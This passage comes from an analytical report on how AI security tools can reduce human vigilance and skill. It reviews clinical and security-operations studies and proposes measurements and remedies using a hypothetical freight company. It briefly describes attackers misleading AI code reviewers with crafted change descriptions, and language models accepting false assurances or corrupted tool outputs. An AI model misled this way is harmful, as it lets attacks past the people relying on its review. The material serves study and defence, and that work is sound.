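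A filter that removes most attacks can make people worse at spotting the rest, because the rest are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, and its employees miss attacks at the rates that Wolfe and colleagues found. Without a filter, they miss 16. A filter then removes 90 of the attacks, which leaves 10 among 910 messages, or about 1%. Employees miss 3 of those 10. If their miss rate had not risen, they would have missed 1.6 on average, so the offset share, the part of the filter's benefit lost to reduced vigilance, is about a tenth. Even if they missed all 10, the company would be better off with the filter.

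A triage tool has a different effect, because it also removes harmless items. Suppose 7 of Tarn's 700 weekly alerts are real attacks. The tool passes 100 alerts to the analysts, including 6 of the real attacks, and closes the other 600, including the seventh. Real attacks now make up 6% of the alerts the analysts receive, up from 1%, which should make the attacks easier to recognize. But they make up only one in 600 of the closed alerts, which the analysts are also supposed to review. The tool therefore probably makes analysts better at their main job and worse at catching its mistakes.

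### Experts given wrong advice

Medicine offers the best recent evidence on how skilled people use AI, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with suggestions from an AI. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half the images.

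The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who was initially right switched to a wrong answer after bad advice from the AI. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less, which suggests that expertise can reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

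Some of the reversals might have happened anyway, since people who repeat an estimate after two weeks rarely give exactly the same figure, and no comparison group repeated the task without the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's suggestion influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first answer did. They describe this as anchoring bias, but it may not be a bias at all. As they acknowledge, giving independent advice a weight of about one half is generally rational, and people usually give it only about 30%.

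Experiments that give doctors more bad advice find much larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

In a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. One group received only correct advice and got 85% of the diagnoses right. The other group received advice with deliberate errors in three of its six cases and got 73% right, so the training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from being misled.

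Neither study included doctors working without advice, so the results can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 75% of cases correctly, correct advice raises that to 85%, and wrong advice lowers it to 65%. Only half of the 20-point difference is then harm. Both studies also gave wrong advice far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This could exaggerate the effect if doctors assumed the AI was as good as the ones they normally use, or understate it, because frequent mistakes give people a reason to become suspicious.

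The doctors in these experiments used an AI for about an hour, and the advice was in front of them each time. The experiments show that experts follow wrong advice, but not how an expert's attention changes after a year in which the advice was nearly always right.

### Do people get worse when the machine is off?

In a 2025 Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues tested whether doctors lose skill as well as attention. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021, but their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI.

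Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

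This result attracted wide attention as the first evidence of its kind from real patients, but deskilling is only one possible explanation. The centres performed 74% more colonoscopies in the later period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Patients were also not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

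The results with the AI switched on strengthen these doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced. Such systems raise detection in most trials. If this one did too, something else that changed between the periods probably lowered detection both with and without the AI. But the gap between 28.4% and 25.3% is small enough to be due to chance, and a loss of skill could also have reduced performance with the AI.

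Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI to mark something, and kept waiting even on days when they worked without it. This matters because people might drop a habit within a week of hearing about it, but would need practice to recover a lost skill.

The study is a reason to measure what people can do without their tools, but it is too weak to establish how much skill they lose. It also doesn't cover Bainbridge's later generations of operators. The Polish doctors had already learned to find adenomas unaided, but an analyst who joins Tarn after the AI tool arrives may never learn to sort 700 alerts in a week without it, and so would have no skill to fall back on if the tool breaks down.

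## Do analysts and programmers trust AI security tools too much?

Researchers have studied complacency in pilots and doctors, but have only recently begun to study it in security staff. In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed 48 articles and warned that as security centres automate more of their work, analysts become more likely to accept a tool's answer without looking for evidence for or against it. Their evidence on automation bias came from older research, such as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulations. The review gives good reason to suspect that analysts trust these tools too much, but it didn't measure whether they do.

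Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about how people and machines should divide the work of responding to incidents. Analysts preferred each task to be either entirely human or entirely automated. But most companies in Darktrace's survey had chosen a mix of the two, letting AI act only after a person approves. Analysts who would rather do a task themselves or hand it over completely may not check the AI's work carefully.

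In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security staff from 17 organizations, all of whom had used language models. The interviewees rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks, above the AI inventing facts. A few admitted that they did not always verify its output. One manager predicted how over-reliance could develop: someone skips a review because the tool has been working well, then skips another, until the AI makes most of the decisions and nobody has noticed.

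In questionnaires, security staff don't report especially high trust in AI tools. Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 professionals for *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, and only 19% reported a high degree of trust in the AI's recommendations. But people can distrust a tool in principle and still approve its recommendations when they are busy. What they do when the AI is wrong is better evidence of whether they trust it too much.

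### Trials in which the AI is right

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) randomly assigned 148 security professionals to investigate two alerts from cloud services with or without an AI agent made by Dropzone AI, which commissioned the study. According to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, those with the agent took 58 minutes on the first alert and 30 on the second, while those without it took 105 and 78. Those with the agent were also more accurate, at 97% against 68% on the first alert and 85% against 63% on the second.

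Dropzone also reports that 94% of the analysts who used its agent viewed AI more positively afterwards. That figure may come from far fewer people than the headline suggests, because every percentage Dropzone gives for their opinions of the agent is consistent with a group of 17 (16 out of 17 is 94%).

The study provides little evidence about complacency. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the Alliance as saying it chose alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If the finding was correct both times, analysts were right to agree with the agent. Dropzone's account mentions no planted errors, which would have tested whether analysts notice the agent's mistakes.

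When the AI is nearly always right, a trial can measure speed but not complacency. Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts and all are correct. An analyst who approves them unread gets the same perfect score as one who investigates each of them, and finishes sooner. Researchers would mistake the first analyst's complacency for productivity. Complacency lowers a score only when the AI is wrong, so researchers need to observe enough of its mistakes. If the AI makes one mistake in 1,000 verdicts, they would need about 30,000 verdicts to see 30 mistakes. They can plant mistakes instead, but planting too many will make people suspicious.

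### A trial with planted mistakes

Microsoft's earlier trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, found that it made their work faster and more accurate. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) also tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested the agent the company sells for handling reported phishing emails. The agent was right about all 93 test emails, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some of its verdicts and attaching plausible reasons. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 got the explanation the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

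In the trial, 167 outside analysts each sorted 25 emails. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and knew that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it cleared one. Each analyst's emails included one phishing email the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly called malicious. The table shows how often the analysts were right.

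| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless, correctly | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly | 54% | 83% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the phishing emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. But they were no more likely than analysts without AI to misjudge emails the agent had wrongly flagged as malicious.

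Some of this relaxation was reasonable. Analysts earned four points for catching a phishing email and one for clearing a harmless email, and they knew that about 5% of the emails the tool cleared were malicious. By the rule for rare threats in the previous section, they should have overruled the tool's clearance only if the evidence was at least 4.75 times (19 × 1/4) as likely for a phishing email as for a harmless one. In a company where missing an attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a false alarm, that threshold would be about 0.02, and relaxing this much would be a serious mistake.

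The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts with the agent first saw the emails it had labeled malicious, so the wrongly cleared one was the only attack among their last 20. People miss more targets when targets are rare. A third group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts. Their results could have separated the two causes, but Bono does not report how they did on the wrongly cleared emails.

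Bono concludes that analysts should not see the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. Microsoft's product already works this way. On the original test collection, analysts who read only the emails the agent flagged found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as analysts without AI.

Whether it is safe to skip the cleared emails depends on how many attacks the agent misses. Bono also modelled an agent that catches 80% of phishing emails and is right about 80% of the emails it flags, which is close to what Microsoft has measured on large samples. About 12% of the emails in Bono's sample from live operations were malicious. At these rates, 1,000 reported emails include about 119 phishing emails, and the agent clears 24 of them along with 857 harmless ones. Reviewing all 881 cleared emails would take analysts about 26 hours and catch 13 of the 24 attacks, or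 one every two hours, which many companies would consider time well spent. (This assumes 1.8 minutes per email. Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but they add up only as minutes.) Analysts as alert as those without AI would catch about 20.

Bono also says that the agents raised productivity without reducing protection, but the trial is too small to rule out a real loss. With the less accurate agent, analysts who skipped the emails it had cleared caught 70% of phishing emails, compared with 79% for analysts without AI. After adjustment for experience, the gap was 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant but was more than the 3 points Bono had suggested as an acceptable difference.

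Sorting the emails took analysts less than an hour, so the trial could not show trust building up over months. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) looked at how trust develops within a session. Participants triaged alerts in a simulated security centre with an AI that sometimes gave misleading advice. Some accepted its advice more often and more quickly as the session went on. Others received misleading advice early and kept checking and overruling the AI even after it had improved.

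Malamas and Koutras conclude that early mistakes can cause lasting distrust. But all their participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so nobody saw mistakes earlier than anyone else. Perhaps only some participants noticed the first mistakes, in which case those who distrusted the AI may have been more observant from the start. Not all the participants were professional analysts, and Malamas and Koutras do not say how many took part.

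### Analysts with real tickets

In a 2026 workshop paper, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested an AI assistant on eight real tickets from a university's security centre. Two of the researchers who built the assistant investigated each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the AI. They report that it saved an average of about 40% of their time, though their figures for all eight tickets combined give 36%.

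The second investigation of a ticket was easier than the first, so the order strongly affected the results. The AI saved 56% of the time when it was used second but only 4% when it was used first. Comparing only the first attempt at each ticket avoids this problem. Those attempts took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the AI, but this compares different tickets, with only four in each group.

The AI was clearly wrong on at least one ticket, where it reported an attack on a database and recommended isolating the computer. When a researcher told it to examine the network traffic, it found that someone had merely requested a picture with "Reverse(1)" in its filename. The researcher caught the mistake, but had built the tool and knew its weaknesses.

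A larger follow-up, *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, covers 108 live tickets that six other analysts at the centre chose to give the assistant. All six had worked there for at least six months. Analysts kept some of the AI's text in the final report for 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%, so they were not approving everything automatically.

When the analysts disagreed with the AI, they nearly always judged the alert less serious than it had. Of the 40 alerts the AI labeled uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. They completely overruled it on seven of the 30 it labeled malicious, and the published totals imply that they accepted all 38 of its benign labels. They judged only two alerts more serious than the AI had, both of which it had labeled uncertain.

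All 38 of those alerts may have been benign, since most alerts are, but nobody independently checked the verdicts. One analyst noticed that the AI had invented a suspicious web address, which the researchers take as a sign that people stayed vigilant. That is some evidence, but the records could reveal only mistakes that somebody caught. If the AI wrongly cleared an attack and the analyst believed it, the records would show them agreeing.

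### Too many false alarms

People can also trust a tool too little. If most of its alarms are false, they may stop paying attention to the real ones. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants judged whether simulated alarms were real. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The second group was 40% slower, and its precision (the share of alarms it judged real that were real) was 47% lower. It did not miss significantly more real attacks.

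The drop in precision could come from the higher share of false alarms, even if participants' judgement didn't get worse. Suppose people recognize 80% of real alarms and wrongly accept 20% of false ones. If half of all alarms are false, 80% of those they accept will be real. If 86% are false, only 39% will be real. Precision would then fall by about half, which is close to what the experiment found.

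Participants had to judge every alarm, but a working analyst can close one unread or turn off the rule that produced it. Ignoring a tool is therefore easier to see in the workplace than in an experiment. Many companies suppress detection rules to reduce their workload, and programmers do something similar with static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that false alarms are a main reason developers ignore these tools or stop using them.

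AI filtering should reduce this problem. In Boughton and Reid's survey, 84% of respondents said AI had cut irrelevant alerts. In Bono's trial, about 12% of reported emails were malicious, while 80% of the emails flagged by the less accurate version of the agent were malicious. Analysts have good reason to keep reading alerts when most of them are real attacks. The remaining danger is that the filter closes a real attack by mistake, and Thurner and colleagues found that security staff who once worried mainly about false alarms now worry more about missed attacks.

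Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees therefore wanted AI to err on the side of raising alarms. This could again leave analysts with too many alerts. Suppose Tarn Freight's AI triage tool normally passes on 100 alerts a week, including six of the seven real attacks. A more cautious setting passes on 300, including all seven. If analysts recognize 90% of the attacks in the shorter list, they catch 5.4 on average. To catch more with the longer list, they must recognize over 77% of the attacks in it, even though only about one alert in 43 is real and reading them all takes 50 hours instead of 17.

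### Programmers and AI reviewers

In an early study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people security-related programming tasks and let some use an AI assistant that often suggested insecure code. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code, yet were more likely to believe that it was secure. The study shows that people can be overconfident about AI code, but it doesn't measure how insecure such code is today, because the assistant used an OpenAI model that is now obsolete.

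That experiment also concerned writing code. When an AI reviews code, people may review it less carefully or not at all, but no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how many flaws human reviewers catch before and after their team gets an AI reviewer. Products such as *Codex Security* and *Claude Security* leave the decision about each patch to a person, but this doesn't show how closely that person reads the patch.

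Code may become safer even if AI review displaces human review. Suppose a human reviewer alone catches 60% of flaws and an AI reviewer catches 70%. If they work independently and the human stays just as careful, together they catch 88%. If the human skims and catches only a fifth of what the AI misses, they catch 76%. If the human stops reviewing, the AI catches 70%. Skimming loses 43% of the expected gain from 60% to 88%, and stopping loses 64%, but in both cases the team catches more flaws than it did before adding the AI.

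This changes if attackers can deceive the AI. Liu and Gao describe an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who wrote misleading descriptions of proposed code changes and refined them step by step. They got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past AI reviewers of the kind companies use. A company whose programmers had stopped reading the code would have had little else to catch those vulnerabilities.

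### When one AI relies on another tool

Some companies have a language model judge the results of another tool that analyses code. In October 2026, Liu and Gao reported that such models can defer to the first tool much as people do. They asked language models whether functions (short sections of a program) were safe, using one version of each function with a known flaw and one that had been repaired. They also gave the models notes that supposedly came from a static analyser. Some notes contained a false assurance that the flawed code included a safety check it lacked, and others contained a false warning that the repaired code lacked the check. The model could disprove either claim by reading the function.

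One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, and 64% when false assurances replaced the true notes on the same functions. Liu and Gao tested seven more models, and four of them lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms, by contrast, didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of any of the 11 model configurations in the study. They helped the DeepSeek model, which correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions instead of 67%, because the warning led it to look for the safety check and find it.

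Some models call nearly everything vulnerable, which leaves little room for a false alarm to change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = increase in "safe" verdicts after false assurances − increase in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms

A model that followed both kinds equally would score zero. The seven additional models averaged +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. The researchers had registered this prediction internally before testing those models, so they did not pick out the pattern afterwards.

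Models seem to miss false assurances mainly because they don't check them, not because they can't. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances while auditing code. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check the notes, it disproved 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. A warning that something is missing prompts the model to look for it, while an assurance gives it a reason to skip the check.

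Bono's analysts did much the same when they questioned the agent's accusations but accepted its clearances, though they had better reason to, because they knew its clearances were more reliable. The results for AI models are limited because Liu and Gao invented the false notes and showed each function without the rest of its program. They also tested only Chinese models, mostly with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might behave differently.

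*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) found a related weakness in language models that investigate network traffic with several tools. When the models accepted a wrong answer from tools whose output the researchers had corrupted, 95% of their explanations cited how many tools agreed. The researchers then gave the models a trust score based on comparison with known cases. In 307 cases, the models still accepted the wrong answer even though the score favored the right one, and 88% of their explanations said the comparison supported the wrong answer. A simple fixed rule that used the same score never followed the corrupted answer.

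One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees described using a second AI agent to point out the first one's mistakes. This works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 90 of 100 attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about one attack gets past both. But if six are of a kind that neither can recognize, at least those six get past both, and a third similar agent would miss them too.

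AI tools may share such blind spots because they use the same underlying model, learned from similar data, or lack the same information. One interviewee's AI kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information that they were routine. A second AI without that information would probably make the same mistake, and an attack that looks routine could get past both. Even tools with different abilities become less independent if one is given the other's verdict first, as Liu and Gao's results show.

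### Will security teams lose basic skills?

One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues expects AI to erode skills, comparing this to how people have forgotten how to read paper maps. The analyst warned that the loss would grow until security centres had a generation of staff who couldn't work without AI. Thurner and colleagues list this as an expectation rather than something interviewees have experienced.

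No published study seems to have measured how well the same analysts work without AI, both before they start using it and a year later. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Bono's trial, where analysts with less than a year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more phishing emails than their more experienced colleagues. Bono thinks this is probably because junior staff sort reported emails every day. This suggests the skill depends on recent practice, so analysts who hand the job to an AI may lose some of it. But senior staff may also differ from juniors in other ways.

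Near the end of the study at the university security centre, one analyst said of the AI tool, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This shows dependence but not necessarily lost skill, because all six analysts had learned to handle tickets before they got the AI. Most of the centre's analysts are students who stay for one or two years, so if newcomers used the AI from their first day, within about two years few of the students would have learned to work without it.

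AI might also help staff learn. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training system had made it much faster to prepare new employees in an office with high turnover. Some of Boughton and Reid's respondents said they now spend less time on routine tickets and more on hunting for intruders, which could build more advanced skills. Like the forecasts of decline, these are opinions, and neither study tested anyone's skills.

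Letting a tool replace a skill can be efficient if the tool performs the task reliably and the company can manage when it fails. Sorting phishing emails by hand might be such a skill. But some of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot an AI's mistakes, while others thought AI was most useful to junior staff. If both are right, the people who rely on AI most will be junior staff who can't reliably spot its mistakes.

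## How can an organization detect and limit overreliance?

To find out whether its staff rely too much on an AI tool, a company has to record their behaviour, preferably starting several months before the tool arrives. It can't find out by asking them, because people who have begun to skim may believe they are still checking. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as behaviour rather than a feeling of trust. People overrely when they accept a wrong answer or hand over a task they should have kept.

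### What to measure

The table proposes indicators for the four main reasons why effort may fall.

| Reason | What to measure | What would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient substitution | Where the saved hours and money went, and how many attacks the tool misses compared with staff | Effort falls only on work the tool has taken over, and the tool does it at least as well |
| Risk compensation | Time to patch, and the share of changed bank details that staff confirm by phone | Precautions that the tool doesn't replace slip after staff hear about it |
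| Moral hazard | The same precautions before and after a change in insurance or warranty terms | Care falls when someone else will pay more of a loss, and recovers when they will pay less |
| Automation complacency | The share of AI-closed alerts that analysts recheck, and the share of planted mistakes they catch | Both fall over months, although nobody has decided to check less |

Time to patch is easy to misread. Suppose Tarn Freight used to patch ten serious flaws a month, taking 10 days for each. After it buys an AI tool, its engineers patch eight in 7 days each and leave the other two open for months. The average improves from 10 days to 7 because it includes only completed patches, so Tarn should also count the flaws still open after 30 days. Patching can also slow down even if the engineers work as hard as before, because a tool that scans code can find more flaws for them to fix.

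*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, suggests measuring an AI defence by its precision (the share of its alarms that are real), its recall (the share of real attacks it flags) and how often people override it. A falling override rate is ambiguous. If a tool wrongly closes six alerts in one month and analysts reverse five, a later fall to two reversals a month may mean that the tool now makes only two mistakes, or that it still makes six and the analysts miss four. Recall is more informative but harder to measure, because the company has to find the attacks that the tool missed.

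Researchers who study advice often ask people for an answer, show them the AI's answer, and measure how far they move towards it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If an analyst rates an alert's severity at 2 out of 10, sees that the AI rated it 8, and settles on 5, the analyst has given the AI's rating a weight of one half. That may be too much or too little, depending on which rating was more accurate, so studies often measure reliance on good and bad advice separately. Reliance on language models is harder to measure because their answers can be partly right, and an analyst may keep some of the AI's text while rejecting its conclusion.

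Testing analysts with the tool switched off shows how much the company depends on it. A poor score indicates how badly an outage would disrupt the company's work, but it doesn't prove that relying on the tool was a mistake, since letting a skill go can be sensible. Budget figures also need careful interpretation. If Tarn spends $100,000 less on triage, its accounts should show whether the money went to testing backups or left the security department.

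### How many closed alerts should someone recheck?

To estimate how many real attacks a tool wrongly closes, a company can recheck a random sample of closed alerts. If a share p of them are real attacks, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 closed alerts is a real attack, reviewers need to check about 3,000 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999) to have a 95% chance of finding one. Dividing 3 by that rate gives nearly the same answer. Tarn's tool closes 600 alerts a week, so 3,000 is five weeks' worth. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 100 hours. Reviewing a sample of 60 a week would take two hours a week and reach 3,000 in 50 weeks.

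This assumes that reviewers recognize every real attack they see. If they recognize 80%, Tarn needs to sample about 3,750 alerts, and if they skim and recognize only a third, it needs about 9,000. Tarn should therefore mix planted mistakes into the sample to measure what share the reviewers catch.

The sample gives only a rough estimate of the tool's error rate. If perfect reviewers find one attack in 3,000 closed alerts, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 in 540 to 1 in 120,000. Showing that reviews aren't worthwhile takes an even larger sample. By the earlier calculation, reviews pay for themselves when the tool wrongly closes more than 1 alert in 4,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, an organization whose reviewers recognize 80% of attacks would have to recheck about 15,000 alerts without finding an attack, at a cost of $30,000.

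A company can review fewer alerts if it knows where mistakes are likely. Suppose half of the wrongly closed attacks are among the tenth of alerts that involve administrator accounts. If one in 200 of those alerts is a real attack, a random sample of about 600 would very likely include at least one. Finding none would be reassuring only about those accounts, so part of the sample should still be drawn at random from all alerts.

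### A study that could identify risk compensation

To identify risk compensation, a study has to separate the direct effect of a tool from the effect of people believing it protects them. Suppose a company with 24 sites buys an AI tool that blocks phishing emails but does nothing about unpatched servers. It installs the tool at six sites every three months, in random order. The sites still waiting are the comparison group, because a company-wide hiring freeze or a new wave of attacks would affect them too. If time to patch rises from 10 days to 14 at sites with the tool, and from 10 to 11 at sites without it, installing the tool added about 3 days.

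The researchers also vary what they tell staff about the tool a month before installation. Staff at a random half of the sites hear that it stops 95% of malicious emails and no other attacks. The rest hear only that it stops 95% of malicious emails. Both messages are true, but the shorter one makes it easier to overrate the tool. If patching slows before installation, and slows more where staff heard the shorter message, their beliefs about the tool are the likely cause. If it slows only after installation, engineers may be busy maintaining the tool. Complacency should appear later, as analysts gradually catch fewer planted mistakes.

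To measure the offset share, the researchers also need to know how many incidents the tool would prevent if effort stayed the same. The company could hold staffing, patch deadlines and checks constant for a year at some randomly chosen sites. Suppose sites without the tool average 20 minor incidents, sites with the tool and constant effort average 8, and sites with the tool where effort can change average 11. Changes in effort would then have offset a quarter of the tool's benefit, because 3 of the 12 incidents it should have prevented still happened. Some of that offset could still be efficient substitution.

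Serious breaches are too rare to be a useful measure in a study of one company. With its AI tool, Tarn's yearly risk of a serious breach is 1.6% before it sensibly cuts effort and 3.2% after. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would have to follow about 1,450 companies in each group for a year. A large vendor or insurer might manage this, but a single company would have to rely on smaller, more frequent outcomes, such as clicks on simulated phishing messages.

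The design has other weaknesses. Staff at different sites may compare what they heard. Attackers blocked at one site may move to one that doesn't have the tool yet, which would make the tool look better than it is.

### Remedies for inattention

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Laboratory research supports this practice. Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people miss rare targets, and in 2007 they found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this on analysts who review an AI's decisions.

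Tarn could plant 12 wrong closures a week among the 600 real ones. If analysts caught 40 of the first 120, Tarn would know they catch about a third, give or take 8 percentage points. The planted mistakes would also make the tool look less consistently reliable, and inconsistent reliability seemed to keep people alert in the 1993 flight experiments.

Planted cases also have drawbacks. Someone has to make them convincing and replace them once analysts recognize them. They cover only the kinds of attack the testers thought of. An analyst may also dismiss a real attack as another test. If managers punish misses, analysts may learn to spot the tests without getting better at detecting real attacks.

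An organization can avoid the need for fakes by requiring staff to review a random sample of the AI's cases. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for cyber defence on submarines that includes this kind of review. The AI would handle some cases alone. For others, a crew member would check the riskiest step or the whole analysis, or the system would send the case to experts ashore. The system would estimate how busy the crew is from signals such as the number of nearby vessels, and show them fewer low-risk cases when they are busy.

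Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach the crew to approve whatever the AI decides, so they require the system to keep every case the AI handled alone and to make people review some of them periodically. They present only a design and report no results.

Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts is mainly useful for learning how good the tool is, because the review itself stops few attacks. Suppose one of the 600 alerts that Tarn's tool closes each week is a real attack. If reviewers check 60 of the 600 and recognize 80% of real attacks, they will catch one about every 12 weeks.

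Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 people who made decisions about food with an AI's help. They also tested making people wait for the AI's suggestion and showing it only on request. The designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation immediately, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

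Security staff might also resist, since deciding first uses up the time that the tool saves. If Tarn's analysts had to investigate all 600 closed alerts themselves, they would lose all 100 hours a week. Tarn could reserve the method for the most serious alerts or for its random sample. A milder version shows analysts the evidence the AI collected but not its recommendation. Conklin and colleagues cite a long-running study of analysts and language models in a working security centre that recommends this.

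Showing the AI's uncertainty takes less time. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with an AI's help. When the AI began its answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still followed some of its wrong answers.

Showing a tool's uncertainty helps only if it tracks the tool's accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models don't express uncertainty reliably. The models often sound certain, partly because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones. Suppose Tarn's tool marks 60 of its 600 weekly closures as uncertain. If nine tenths of its mistakes are among those 60, reviewing them is a good use of two hours. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, only a tenth of the mistakes are there, and the display gives analysts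 a false reason to ignore the other 540. Tarn can find out which is true by reviewing a sample from each group.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest adding friction, such as an extra click or a disclaimer before someone accepts an answer. These steps are easy to implement, but an analyst who approves hundreds of closures a week will probably learn to click through them.

Practice without the tool is a remedy for deskilling. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing instrument failures. A security analyst's work is almost entirely mental, so practice may matter even more for analysts than for pilots.

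Tarn could have its analysts sort one day's alerts by hand each month. At 140 alerts a day, this takes about 23 hours instead of 3, which four analysts can barely manage. If the tool keeps running with its verdicts hidden from the analysts, Tarn loses no protection and can compare the two sets of verdicts afterwards. The extra 20 hours a month are justified only if Tarn would need analysts who can sort alerts by hand, either during an outage or to judge the tool's work.

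### When the cut is deliberate

These remedies are designed for cases where someone failed to pay attention. Suppose Tarn's analysts catch 90% of planted mistakes, and the finance director halves the patching budget because the security team is doing so well. The director has been paying close attention, and planted mistakes can't reveal the cut. The analysts' good scores may even have encouraged it.

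The right remedy depends on why the director made the cut. If the tool has made half the patching unnecessary, Tarn should let the cut stand. If the director mistook a tool that stops 95% of email attacks for one that stops 95% of all attacks, the simplest remedy is to give the director the correct figure. Tarn could also require anyone who proposes a cut to write down which attacks the tool stops and how the company knows. But correct figures won't help if the director knows that customers and suppliers would bear most of the loss. Then the pressure has to come from outside the company, through contracts, liability or regulation.

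Fixed minimum controls limit people's freedom to cut precautions, so they can work whatever the reason for the cut. Tarn might require its engineers to install critical patches within 14 days, and require two people to approve any change of bank details. Insurers already demand some such controls. But the Israeli evidence in favour of basic precautions may not apply to firms that adopt them only because they are required to.

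Minimum controls can also waste money. Suppose Tarn's board sets a minimum of $216,000 a year for security effort, which is the right amount if the AI tool stops 75% of attacks. The finance director believes the tool stops 95% and would spend only $41,000. The minimum lowers the combined cost of effort and expected losses by about $216,000 a year if the true figure is 75%, but raises it by about $97,000 if the director is right. The minimum is therefore worth having if the chance that the director is wrong is more than about 31%.

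A minimum requirement works best when the company can verify the result. For example, Tarn can scan a server to confirm that engineers have patched it. But if Tarn requires analysts to review every closed alert, they may approve 600 alerts after ten seconds each, without properly reviewing them.

### Laws and official guidance

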